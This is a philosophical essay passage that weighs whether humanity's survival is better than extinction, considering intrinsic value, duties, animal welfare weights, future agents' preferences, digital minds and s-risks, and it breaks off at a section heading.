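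One might doubt that an achievement can matter apart from what it does for anyone. Suppose people all over the world held up lights that formed a beautiful pattern visible only from space, with nobody there to see it. This would be pointless if the participants got nothing out of it. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but replies that science is different because it pursues something of real value and people can identify with its success even if they will not live to see it. This reply is reasonable, although those who value only welfare will say that understanding nature matters because of what it does for the people who understand it.

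The value of completing worthwhile projects, such as science, does not depend on welfare, so it still counts for something if the people who complete them are miserable. It could justify another thousand difficult years if humanity needed them to finish these projects. After that, it would give no further reason to survive, so it could not justify an endless future of misery.

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that earlier generations made grave sacrifices for later ones, and that we would wrong them if we let humanity end and made those sacrifices pointless. This argument fails if future lives are bad, because Kaczmarek and Beard say that the sacrifices are worthwhile only if later people have lives worth living. Even if those lives are good, it is unclear how long humanity has to last for the sacrifices to have been worthwhile. The people who eradicated smallpox have already spared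 millions of their successors from it, and extinction next century would not undo that. Knutzen is sceptical of obligations to the past, and Fanciullo finds Finneron-Burns's criticism of the argument convincing.

### When these values conflict with welfare

Anyone who gives humanity a value of its own must say how much bad welfare that value can outweigh. Suppose we add a fixed amount to the total view's score whenever humanity survives. The table uses invented amounts and varies the number of terrible lives among the 1,000 billion future people in the sample future.

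| Value of humanity's continuation | What survival adds in the sample future | Survival is worse if terrible lives exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,200 billion | 25% of future lives |
| 200 billion | 9,400 billion | 25.5% |
| 2,000 billion | 11,200 billion | 30% |
| 20,000 billion | 29,200 billion | 75% |

If humanity is given the largest amount of value considered, its survival would be good even if almost three-quarters of future people had terrible lives. The smallest positive amount hardly affects whether survival is good.

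Fanciullo argues that we have no principled way to choose the point at which negative welfare outweighs humanity's additional value. He imagines an indefinitely long future in which every life is barely worth living, then changes the lives one at a time into lives that are barely *not* worth living. Defenders of additional value will presumably say that survival is better than extinction at the start and worse at the end, so their verdict has to change somewhere in between. If it changes as soon as total welfare becomes negative, humanity's supposedly great value makes a difference only when total welfare is exactly zero. If it changes later, any particular point seems arbitrary.

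Defenders could say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit's example was Einstein and Bach. Perhaps neither was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal, since one more important paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Achievement and suffering may be just as hard to compare precisely. Fanciullo replies that this only moves the problem, because there must still be a point where survival becomes definitely worse than extinction.

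Fanciullo admits that this does not refute additional value views, since the true boundary might exist even if we cannot find it. This concession seems important because many ordinary choices are like this. A writer may be willing to delay a painful operation to finish a novel without being able to say exactly how much pain the novel is worth. That does not mean the novel is worth nothing to her. His argument is a good reason not to rely on humanity's value in close cases, but it is not a good reason to deny that humanity has any.

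The best reply makes humanity's value depend on how people's lives go. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo accepts that many views of this kind avoid the problem entirely, although they face another challenge. On one such view, we would count the 2,000 billion in the table only if future welfare is positive on balance. Survival would then become bad once 25% of lives are terrible, just as on the total view. Humanity's value would still make a good future worth more, and so justify greater sacrifices for it.

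However, a sharp cut-off has the odd result that one person's misfortune could wipe out 2,000 billion units of value when total welfare is barely positive. We can avoid this by letting humanity's value shrink steadily as the share of terrible lives rises, until it reaches zero at 25%. In the sample future, where 2% of future lives are terrible, humanity's value would be 1,840 billion units. On either version, humanity's value gives us more reason to care about a good future, but it cannot make a bad future worth having.

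### Causing extinction and failing to prevent it

Ranking extinction as better or worse than survival does not by itself entitle anyone to cause it or give anyone a duty to prevent it.

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns considers four possible objections to extinction from this standpoint: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because only these give particular people grounds for complaint, and neither a civilisation nor someone who is never born can object.

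On this contractualist view, killing everyone is therefore wrong, whatever the future would have been like. But if everyone freely chose not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, humanity could die out without anyone doing wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) object that contractualism does not itself rule out claims by possible people. They draw on Parfit's suggestion that existing can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing.

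If contractualists accept these claims, they also have to consider the complaints of people whose lives would be terrible. In the sample future, each person has a 98% chance of a good life and a 2% chance of a terrible one. A contractualist who looks at each person's prospects could conclude that everyone would accept the gamble. But if contractualists look at how each life turns out, the people at −30 have the strongest complaints, and those complaints count against continuing.

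Other theories of duty treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. On these theories, it is wrong to release a virus that kills everyone, even to spare later generations from suffering. We also have a duty to stop an asteroid if we can do so without sacrificing too much, because eight billion people would otherwise die. But this duty is to the people alive now, and it would be just as strong if humanity were going to die out shortly afterwards anyway. If the threat were an otherwise harmless infection that made everyone sterile, there would be nobody to save from death. A duty to prevent extinction would then depend on a duty to create people, which many people reject.

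DiGiovanni opposes any attempt to raise extinction risk but doubts that duty or virtue clearly favours reducing it. The doubt about virtue is understandable. A virtuous person would not gamble with everyone's lives, because that would be reckless and callous. But whether a virtuous person would devote a career to preventing extinction is less clear. Gratitude to past generations and hope for later ones might count in favour, while compassion for those who will suffer if humanity goes on might count against. Being told only to act as a virtuous person would does not settle which of these virtues should prevail.

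Religious ethics can support a duty to continue the human species that does not depend on predictions about future welfare. Stefan Riedener examines existential risk from the perspective of Thomism, the Christian tradition that follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas condemned suicide partly because life is a gift from God, who alone may decide when it ends. A Thomist can say the same about humanity destroying itself. Aquinas also thought that the command to be fruitful applies to humanity as a whole, so monks and nuns may remain childless as long as enough other people have children. On this view, unlike on contractualism, it would be wrong for everyone to choose not to have children, even if nobody minded.

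The argument against self-destruction does not extend as easily to natural disasters. If only God may decide when humanity ends, an asteroid might be God's decision. A Thomist could answer that we treat illnesses without thinking we are defying God. They could add that love of one's neighbour requires us to save people from asteroids too, but that is again a duty to people who are already alive.

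### What most people think

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people share Parfit's view that killing the last 1% of people would make a far bigger difference than killing the first 99%. They asked 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American publics and from British students, to compare extinction with catastrophes that humanity could recover from.

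Participants thought that we need to prevent human extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad in Parfit's sense. More of them did when they were asked about an animal species instead of humans, when the extinction caused less direct harm, such as through everyone becoming sterile, or when they were prompted to think about long-term consequences. When a catastrophe kills billions of people, we seem to focus mostly on those deaths and hardly think about what comes afterwards.

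The answers about animals fit the conservative view fairly well. Many people would be sorry if there were no zebras, though few want there to be as many as possible. It is harder to tell whether participants valued humanity in the same way. Most found extinction uniquely bad when survival would lead to a utopia, so they evidently cared about what the future would be like. But people in a utopia would be happier, live more justly and probably achieve more than people do now, so participants who cared about any of these things could have given the same answer.

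## Counting farmed and wild animals

The survival of zebras as a species requires only a few thousand of them. On views that add up welfare, how well each animal's life goes also matters, and there are so many farmed and wild animals that counting them can change whether reducing the risk of human extinction is good or bad.

In the sample future, survival adds 1,000 billion people and 9,200 billion units of welfare, or 9.2 units per person. If each person's existence also led to 9.2 animal lives with welfare of −1 each, the net gain would be zero. With ten such lives per person, survival would be bad even on the total view. If human survival instead prevented 9.2 such lives per person, the gain would double. These calculations include only animals whose existence or welfare depends on human survival, since other animals' welfare would be the same either way.

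### How many animals there are

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). That was 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates that people also slaughtered about 130 billion farmed fish in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. At these rates, people slaughter about 2,000 farmed animals for each 73-year human lifetime.

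Farmed shrimps and insects already outnumber all of these. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* (McKay and Shah, 2025) estimates that farmers slaughtered 1.6 trillion chickens, fish, shrimps and insects in 2023. Its middle forecast for 2033 is 5.9 trillion, 95% of them shrimps and insects. The forecast for insects alone ranges from 1.6 to 17.8 trillion, because it is unclear whether insect farms will make money.

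Wild animals far outnumber farmed ones. O'Brien (2024) cites estimates of between 10 trillion and more than 1,000 trillion vertebrates, most of them wild. That is roughly 1,000 to 100,000 for every person. There are also at least a hundred million insects and other small invertebrates per person.

### How to weight their welfare

Few people think that a beetle's pain matters as much as a person's. One way to compare them is to estimate each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and worst that its members can feel at any moment. Since nobody can measure this directly, some people use neuron counts as a proxy. If an animal has a fraction *n* of a person's neurons, we can give it a weight of *n*, the square root of *n*, or *n* raised to some other power.

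The choice of power matters most for the smallest animals. A zebrafish has about one neuron for every 8,600 of ours, so one person counts as much as about 8,600 zebrafish if we weight animals by neuron count, but only about 93 if we weight them by the square root of neuron count. The populations and neuron counts below come from *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*. The last two columns multiply each group's population by the weight of one animal, scaled so that all living people together total 1.

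| Group | Alive at any time | Neurons in each | Weight by neuron count | Weight by square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.1 billion | 86 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Farmed chickens | 27 billion | 221 million | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| Farmed fish | 223 billion | 10 million | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Wild mammals | 316 billion | 200 million | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| Wild fish | 1,000 trillion | 10 million | 14 | 1,330 |
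| Soil ants | 50,000 trillion | 250,000 | 18 | 10,500 |
| Soil mites and springtails | 9.5 million trillion | 3,000 to 6,000 | 52 | 243,000 |

These figures are rough. The neuron counts for mites and springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects) are guesses by a chatbot. If there were 10 trillion wild fish instead of 1,000 trillion, the fish would count for less in total than people if weighted by neuron count.

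Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation like ours settles space and takes animals along. This future has a positive expected value if people and animals are weighted by neuron count, because happy people dominate the total, but a negative one if they are weighted by the square root of neuron count, because suffering wild animals then dominate.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a settled planet has a million insects for every person, each with 100,000 neurons and a welfare level that is as bad for an insect as −1 is for a person. If animals are weighted by neuron count, the million insects count as much as about 1.2 people, so they subtract 1.2 units from the person's 9.2. If animals are weighted by the square root of neuron count, the insects count as much as 1,080 people and subtract 1,080 units.

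The model also relies on guesses about how happy people and insects are, how many insects there will be per person, and whether humanity will eventually improve wild animals' lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing these guesses could flip the sign again, and conclude that extrapolating from today's world does not settle whether such a future would be good.

Neither weighting has much evidence behind it. Adam Shriver, in a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, found no good reason to think that neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. Rethink Priorities instead reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species, looking for signs of complex thought, complex decision-making and rich emotion. It combined several models of how these traits relate to the intensity of pleasure and pain, then adjusted for the probability that each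 species feels anything. The median estimates, as a share of the human range, are 0.33 for chickens, 0.09 for carp, 0.03 for shrimps and 0.01 for black soldier flies.

The group's newer estimates, in a book by Bob Fischer, are close to *n* raised to the power of 0.188, which gives small animals much more weight than the square root does. The next table shows how badly off farmed chickens, fish and shrimps would have to be, on average, to cancel the gain from survival if the sample future keeps today's ratio of these animals to people. An animal at −2 is as badly off, relative to its own range, as a person at −2.

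| Weighting | Weight of one chicken | Average welfare that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | 1/390 | −770 |
| Square root of neuron count | 1/20 | −18.5 |
| Rethink Priorities' middle estimates | 1/3 | −2.1 |
| Neuron count to the power of 0.188 | 1/3 | −1.1 |

If animals are weighted by neuron count, farmed animals could hardly change the verdict on whether survival is good, because their lives would have to be worse than even the terrible human lives in the sample future, which are set at −30. If they are weighted by Rethink Priorities' estimates, fairly mild misery on farms would be enough to make survival bad.

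These estimates assume that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare. Rethink Priorities thinks that dropping this assumption might cut the animals' weights by about two-thirds, which would move −2.1 to about −6. The estimates are also very uncertain. The range for chickens is 0.002 to 0.87, and its lower end is close to the weight based on neuron count. The method records each trait as present or absent, although many come in degrees. Replying in June 2026 to *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Fischer agreed with the criticisms but noted that recording degrees would lower some estimates, while better research on neglected animals such as fish and flies would raise others. He has never taken the precise numbers very seriously. But the project does show that we have no good grounds for assuming that farmed animals count for almost nothing.

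### If only humans die out

If an engineered pandemic killed every human but spared most other species, farming would end, and forests and grassland would spread over abandoned fields and cities.

The end of farming would probably be good for animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average life on a factory farm is worse than no life at all, because of confinement, stress and breeding that leaves fast-growing chickens in pain. But *Compassion by the Pound*, a book they cite, rates the lives of beef cattle and dairy cows as worth living, though not those of caged hens and pigs. Experts disagree about chickens raised for meat.

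The return of wild habitat could matter far more than the end of farming. Under square-root weighting, the ants, termites, mites and springtails in the world's soils count for over 500,000 times as much as all farmed chickens, fish and shrimps. If human extinction increased their numbers by even 1%, that would outweigh the end of farming unless farmed lives are thousands of times worse than theirs. Even if such small creatures feel nothing, a 20% rise in wild mammals and birds would add as much weight as farmed chickens and fish have now.

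It is not certain that people reduce the total number of wild animals. The conservation group WWF reported a 68% average decline in monitored vertebrate populations since 1970. O'Brien points out that this figure measures the loss of biodiversity, not the total number of animals, and that many small animals can replace a few large ones. Forests have also been growing back in some rich countries. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think humanity's main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their populations, and they expect this to continue.

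Whether this effect is good depends on whether typical wild animals have lives worth living. The next table assumes that farmed animals have bad lives on average and that people reduce wild animal populations.

| Event | If typical wild lives are bad | If typical wild lives are good |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans die out | Farming ends but wild suffering grows, which probably favours survival | Farming ends and wild happiness grows, which favours extinction |
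| Most animals die too | Farming and wild suffering both end, which favours extinction | Farming ends but so does wild happiness, which probably favours survival |

As far as animals are concerned, a pessimist about nature therefore has more reason to prevent a pandemic than an asteroid impact that would also kill most animals, while an optimist has more reason to prevent the impact. But this difference may be temporary, because unless the impact sterilised the planet, surviving animals would probably repopulate it long before Earth became uninhabitable.

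The case for pessimism about wild animals' lives starts from how most animals reproduce. If a pair of fish spawn 10,000 young and the population stays level, only about two live to replace their parents. The other 9,998 starve, fall ill or are eaten, many within days. O'Brien accepts the increasingly common view that most wild animals have bad lives for such reasons. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* likewise suggests that most animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, except perhaps those that live longer than about three years.

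But a painful death does not make a life bad if enough good came before it, and even a short-lived animal lives most of its life before it starts dying. The youngest animals also have the least developed nervous systems, so many of those 9,998 fish may die before they can feel anything. We may misjudge the rest by imagining ourselves in their place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz remark that a person would freeze where a polar bear is comfortable. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* puts soil animals and wild fish at −0.25 and wild mammals and birds at +0.33, on a scale where 1 is fully happy, but both figures are guesses. Nobody has good enough evidence to rule out +0.25 for the small animals, and there are so many of them that this change would reverse the sign of the world's total welfare on most weightings.

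### Farming and nature over the long run

Today's farms matter less if humanity long outlasts animal farming. With a constant population of eight billion, the 1,000 billion people in the sample future would take about 9,000 years to be born. If farming continued at its present scale for 200 years and then stopped, it would cover about 2% of that time. On Rethink Priorities' estimates, farmed animals would then have to average about −93, instead of −2.1, to cancel the gain from survival.

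Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, could end animal farming even if people's moral views changed little. A comment on McKay and Shah's forecast quotes predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus that the number of chickens slaughtered will peak, then fall to 64 billion in 2052 and 9 billion in 2122. The forecasters expected cheap substitutes to cause most of the decline. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also hope that people will extend their concern to animals, as they have extended it to more and more other people, but note that meat consumption per person has grown for over 50 years.

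O'Brien warns against treating the end of animal farming as inevitable. People might keep buying "natural" meat even if an identical substitute were available, and might breed animals for new purposes, such as growing organs for transplant. Medical researchers already use animals whose immune systems have been deliberately weakened, which makes them get sick more easily. If settlers took fish or insect farms into space, farming would last far longer than the estimated 200 years.

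If humanity survives, people could also change the lives of wild animals. They already vaccinate some against rabies, and with better tools they might prevent much more disease and hunger. If wild animals' lives are bad, human extinction would end the chance to improve them. But DiGiovanni doubts that people would intervene by default, because many environmentalists, and even many ethical vegans, object to interfering with nature.

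People might instead take wildlife to other planets. Toby Ord has suggested moving species there before Earth becomes uninhabitable, but O'Brien thinks this could cause suffering on a huge scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay also raises the possibility of directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other worlds with life.

DiGiovanni argues that even a tiny chance of humans spreading wild-animal suffering beyond Earth could outweigh everything they might do for animals here. A one-in-a-million chance that they fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or with computer simulations of it, adds as much wild suffering in expectation as there is on Earth. A million planets is a small number for space settlement, since the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars.

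Let *q* be the probability that survivors spread wildlife, *M* the number of Earths' worth they would create, and *r* the share of Earth's own wild suffering that they would prevent. If wild suffering after human extinction is set at 1, expected wild suffering after survival is 1 − *r* + *qM*. Survival reduces expected wild suffering only if *r* is greater than *qM*. With DiGiovanni's numbers, *qM* is 1, so even ending all wild suffering on Earth would only offset the expected suffering elsewhere. But if survivors filled 10,000 planets instead of a million, *qM* would be 0.01, and preventing just over 1% of Earth's wild suffering would be enough.

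No data support any particular value of *q* or *M*. A one-in-a-million chance of *some* wildlife beyond Earth seems much too low, given that serious people already propose putting it there. A million thriving biospheres seem less likely, since making even Mars habitable is beyond present technology and settlers might prefer enclosed habitats with few animals. The planets would also have to keep their wildlife for as long as Earth does. If Earth's wildlife lasted another 500 million years and theirs lasted 5 million, each planet would count as only a hundredth of an Earth.

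DiGiovanni makes this argument from a suffering-focused view. On the total view, the argument also has to assume that the new animals' lives would be bad on average. If their lives would be good, their numbers would count just as strongly in favour of survival. People who could fill a million planets with animals might also be able to breed animals that suffer much less than those on Earth, or to help any that already live elsewhere. If a happy biosphere is as likely as a miserable one of the same size and intensity, the two possibilities cancel on the total view, but not for someone who gives suffering extra weight.

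## What surviving agents would want and how much suffering they might cause

In a future where people have very powerful technology, almost everything would depend on what they want, including how many animals they would take into space and how well those animals would live. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore base their main case for optimism on the preferences of future agents, meaning whoever has the power to shape the future, whether human, descended from humans or artificial. They compare these preferences with our *reflected* preferences, the ones we would have after an ideal process of moral reflection. Their argument has six steps.

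1. Future agents will have the technology to shape the world according to their preferences.
2. Many of these preferences will be about more than their own lives.
3. Such preferences will match our reflected preferences, or be indifferent to what we value, much more often than they will oppose it.
4. Future agents will therefore deliberately create much more value than disvalue.
5. The difference will be larger than any harm they cause as a side effect.
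6. So if humanity survives, the future will be good in expectation.

Suppose that on reflection we would want every sentient being to be happy. Someone who wants the same has *parallel* preferences. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with shrines to himself has *orthogonal* preferences, because each of us is neutral about what the other values. A sadist, who wants others to suffer for its own sake, has *anti-parallel* preferences.

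The argument can hold even if most possible futures are bad. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. In one, agents with parallel preferences create 100 units of value. In the other nine, indifferent agents cause a little more harm than good, so each of those futures has a value of −5. The expected value is (100 − 45) / 10 = 5.5.

### Competition and power

Technology makes it easier to help people. Someone who finds an injured stranger can now call an ambulance instead of carrying the stranger home. But technology also makes it easier to harm people, and it does not guarantee that anyone's preferences will prevail. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) warns that competition might determine the long-term future without anyone choosing it, even if nearly everyone had the same good values.

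Competition might also change what agents want, which is a reason to doubt the second premise. Altruism probably evolved because our ancestors could not easily work out when helping others would be to their advantage, and in small groups of relatives it often was. More calculating agents could cooperate exactly when it benefited them, so agents who also helped when it didn't might be outcompeted.

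Brauner and Grosse-Holz use Paul Christiano's reply that altruists who plan far ahead will see that they need resources to do good later, so they will compete for them as hard as anyone else. Selection would then favour patience rather than selfishness. Carl Shulman adds that in a race to settle space, agents who want to create value would be only slightly slower than agents who just want to expand. Brian Tomasik is less hopeful, because humane values have only mild control over the world today and it would be surprising if they gained much more.

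Christiano's reply shows that altruists could survive competition, but not that they would win it. DiGiovanni points out that sadists, like altruists, can be patient. Competition also favours agents who want more of their own kind to exist, whether or not the new lives are good.

Future agents could end the competition by agreeing on common rules or setting up a single world authority. The outcome would then depend heavily on who was in charge. MacAskill notes that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right moral view. A dictator who could live indefinitely would also have selfish reasons to plan for the very distant future.

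Malevolent rulers are a problem for the third premise as well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that because there are so many possible preferences, values that drift away from ours are much more likely to end up unrelated to them than exactly opposed. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, for example, would not be opposed to people being happy. This is a good argument about random drift, but human cruelty is not random. People hate their enemies and want revenge on them, and some enjoy causing pain.

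They answer that kindness is much more common. Societies have laws against hurting people but not against helping them. If 5% of people want to torment some group and 95% object, far fewer than 5% will actually do it. This is reassuring about societies where the 95% can enforce their laws, but not about one where a member of the 5% becomes dictator.

### Agreement and indifference

The third premise would be easiest to defend if future agents were likely to share our reflected preferences. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to be more intelligent and to have more time for philosophy. These agents might also have machines that let them feel what another being feels.

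MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would produce agreement. People with different values agree today about the importance of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. People whose views are close now may end up far apart after long reflection, like two people who keep walking in different directions from the same place. People might also learn what they would want after such reflection and decide to ignore it.

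Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most of us want only so much for ourselves. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants may also be unlimited, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

These are reasons to expect indifference rather than opposition. On the total view, they make the future less valuable but don't by themselves make it bad. The danger is greater on suffering-focused views. DiGiovanni argues that any surviving civilisation will be biased towards thinking life worth spreading, so even people with carefully considered versions of today's common values might create a great deal of extreme suffering along with the happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that their argument is less convincing for anyone whose preferences, after reflection, are unusual.

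Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on parallel preferences as on anti-parallel ones. DiGiovanni's guess is 10 times at most. If a given amount of resources can produce equally intense happiness or suffering, deliberate creation does more good than harm as long as suffering counts for less than 40 times as much as happiness, or less than 10 times on DiGiovanni's figure. MacAskill, allowing for uncertainty between moral views, would give bad things about 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones. With a weight in that range, deliberate creation would still do more good than harm on Brauner and Grosse-Holz's ratio, but might not on DiGiovanni's.

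### Harm that nobody intends

Most suffering that people cause today comes from indifference or laziness. Farmers do not confine chickens to make them suffer, and slave owners mostly wanted cheap labour. These cases count against the fifth premise, because the victims were harmed much more than anyone else benefited.

Orthogonal preferences can also lead people to work against each other. Conservationists want to keep ecosystems as they are, and people who worry about wild animals want them to suffer less. These goals aren't opposites, but the two groups may still disagree about whether to clear a forest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such groups have far more room for compromise than groups whose goals are directly opposed. They might agree, for instance, to keep the forest and use biotechnology to reduce the suffering in it.

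A compromise of this kind protects animals only because some people defend them, and sentient machines might have fewer defenders. If computers can support consciousness, future agents could create digital minds for work, experiments or entertainment. These minds could greatly outnumber their creators, so the value of the future might depend mainly on how well the digital minds fared.

We have little idea what a digital mind's welfare would be if its makers did not care about it. In animals, evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Shulman suggests several reasons:

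- Animals escape from pain quickly but prolong pleasure, so a short pain has to be more intense to teach as much.
- A single deadly injury can cost an animal more offspring than any single success can gain it.
- An animal that never tired of a pleasure might keep eating and do nothing else, so pleasures fade. Pains have less need to.

Designers would not have to copy any of this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that even slight concern for digital minds could prevent most of their suffering, unless suffering made them much better at their jobs.

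It may be optimistic to expect even slight concern for suffering. Someone in 1921 might have predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause, but they would not have foreseen factory farming. Digital minds are stranger to us than chickens are, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the owners of such minds would have a motive to believe they feel nothing and could design them never to complain.

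The fifth premise could still be true if some agents deliberately created happy minds. The human brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy, and only some of that supports conscious experience. A digital mind designed only to be happy might therefore produce far more happiness from the same resources.

Suppose future agents use 100 units of resources on mildly unhappy working minds, each unit producing −1 of welfare. They also use one unit on blissful minds and a fortieth of a unit on tormented ones. If minds built for bliss or torment feel 200 times as much per unit as working minds, total welfare is −100 + 200 − 5 = +95. If they feel only 50 times as much, it is −100 + 50 − 1.25, or about −51. Nobody has built such a mind, so we cannot say which multiple is more realistic. Both totals also count happiness and suffering equally. If suffering counted five times as much, even the first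 total would be negative.

### Complex value and simple disvalue

Many people who care about the long-term future think value is complex. They think a very good future needs several things together, such as happiness, freedom, friendship and knowledge, and that a future without one of them may lose most of its value. Many of them would refuse to spend their lives in Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them any experiences they liked but cut them off from reality.

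DiGiovanni observes that suffering can be very bad on its own. According to Thomas Hurka, a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure may be good, but not very good, while a world containing only intense physical pain is vastly worse than nothing. If value depends on combining several things and disvalue does not, a future that goes almost right could contain plenty of suffering and little of value.

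In a model by MacAskill and Moorhouse, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only 1/32, or about 0.03. The product cannot be negative, so we have to count suffering separately to tell whether a future is bad. The next table does this by subtracting a fixed amount from every future's value.

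| Value lost to suffering | Average value with one factor | Average value with five factors | Five-factor futures worse than nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.03 | None |
| 0.01 | +0.49 | +0.02 | 51% |
| 0.05 | +0.45 | −0.02 | 82% |

An amount of suffering that hardly matters if value is simple can therefore make the future bad on average if value is complex. In the middle row, just over half of the five-factor futures are bad, but the average is still positive because a few very good futures outweigh the bad ones.

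This argument does not work for someone who thinks happiness is the only good, since happiness is as simple as suffering. Multiplying the factors is also too harsh for most people who value other things, because it implies that a world of happy, free and loving people would be worth nothing if they had no knowledge. Hurka, by contrast, allows that even mindless pleasure may be better than nothing. The simplicity of suffering also does not mean that anyone will produce much of it. MacAskill expects future people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones. DiGiovanni's point is strongest when combined with the possibility of neglected digital minds, because then there would be a lot of suffering without anyone wanting it.

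### Far below the best

MacAskill and Moorhouse use their model to argue that a near-best future is a narrow target. They set the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best feasible future, roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at 1. They argue that very few futures would reach even 0.5 unless people deliberately aim for what is best.

On the total view, a good future could still achieve only a small fraction of the value that was possible. Our descendants could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve a 20-billionth of what was possible. Some good uses of resources may also be far better than others. Even a civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy with happy people could fall well short if other kinds of minds could be much happier.

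One of their examples is a "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, without war and with very little animal suffering. To illustrate how different views might score it, they give it 0.0001 on an unbounded view such as the total view. That score means the utopia is as good as a one-in-10,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

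A score of 0.0001 is still above zero, so this utopia is better than extinction. On the total view, the sample future adds 9,200 billion units of welfare, and it would add the same amount even if a future a trillion times better were possible. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of low-scoring futures as barren or neutral, since all the joy and freedom in them would be real. He adds that the essays leave out futures worse than extinction to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely.

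The narrow-target claim therefore matters more for setting priorities, where one can multiply the chance of survival by the quality of what survives, than for deciding whether survival is good. It also does not imply that the future's expected value is close to zero. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the essays in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people design them. MacAskill estimates that the future, if we survive, will be worth 5% to 10% of the best feasible one.

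On some views, however, a nearly ideal future could be worse than extinction. Suppose there is a limit to how much value good things can add, but no limit to how much bad things can subtract. If one star system of happy people adds half the maximum, and each system of miserable people is as bad as that one is good, two miserable systems cancel all the good in any number of happy ones. A civilisation spread across the 10²² stars within reach would then have to be almost perfect to be better than extinction.

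### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Even on the total view, which has no such limit, enough suffering can outweigh a good future. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes three types of s-risk. *Incidental* s-risks are unintended consequences of pursuing other large-scale goals, for example if digital workers used on a mass scale suffered. *Agential* s-risks come from intentional harm, for instance by a sadistic dictator. *Natural* s-risks need no agents, and would include wild animals suffering on a vast number of planets that people had never visited.

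Natural s-risks are the same whether or not humanity survives, unless survivors reduce them, so they mostly cancel out when we compare survival with extinction. The other two types can count against survival. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, cautions that specific examples are only informed guesses, just as medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb.

Agents who aren't sadists might also cause suffering. They could threaten to torment digital minds to extort resources from people who care about those minds, and carry out the threat if those people refused. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if agents spent 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats and the rest on the best things possible, the future would lose 2% of its value if good and bad were weighted equally. If bad things counted 100 times as much, the bad in that future would outweigh the good.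 Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect threats to use few resources because everyone does better by cooperating. DiGiovanni replies that, according to game theory, even rational agents can fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all.

A small chance of a very bad future can cancel a large chance of a good one. Suppose survival has a 99% chance of leading to the sample future and a 1% chance of leading to a larger future in which everyone has a terrible life at −30. The chance of the sample future contributes 0.99 × 9,200 = 9,108 billion units to the expected value of survival. If the larger future contained 30,360 billion people, about 30 times as many as the sample future adds, the chance of it would contribute 0.01 × 30,360 × (−30) = −9,108 billion. Survival would then be no better than extinction on the total view. A civilisation that settled space could easily be much larger than this.

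But the future could also be very large and happy. Suppose it is as large as the miserable one and everyone in it has a life at +10. If both futures are large enough, the sample future hardly affects the total, and survival is good as long as the happy future is more than three times as likely as the miserable one. If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, the happy future has to be more than 12 times as likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest a ratio of 40, but it covers only what agents create on purpose. It would be high enough in both cases if it also applied to these probabilities. Anyone who expects most astronomical suffering to be a side effect needs a separate reason to think happy futures are that much more likely.

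## What would follow human extinction

If humanity died out, another civilisation might later settle the same region of space. Someone who expects human expansion into space to do more harm than good may prefer a universe with nobody in it, but human extinction might not produce one. In the formula, *X* would then include the value of that civilisation multiplied by the chance that it arises, plus the welfare of wild animals left on Earth.

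### Another species, or someone from elsewhere

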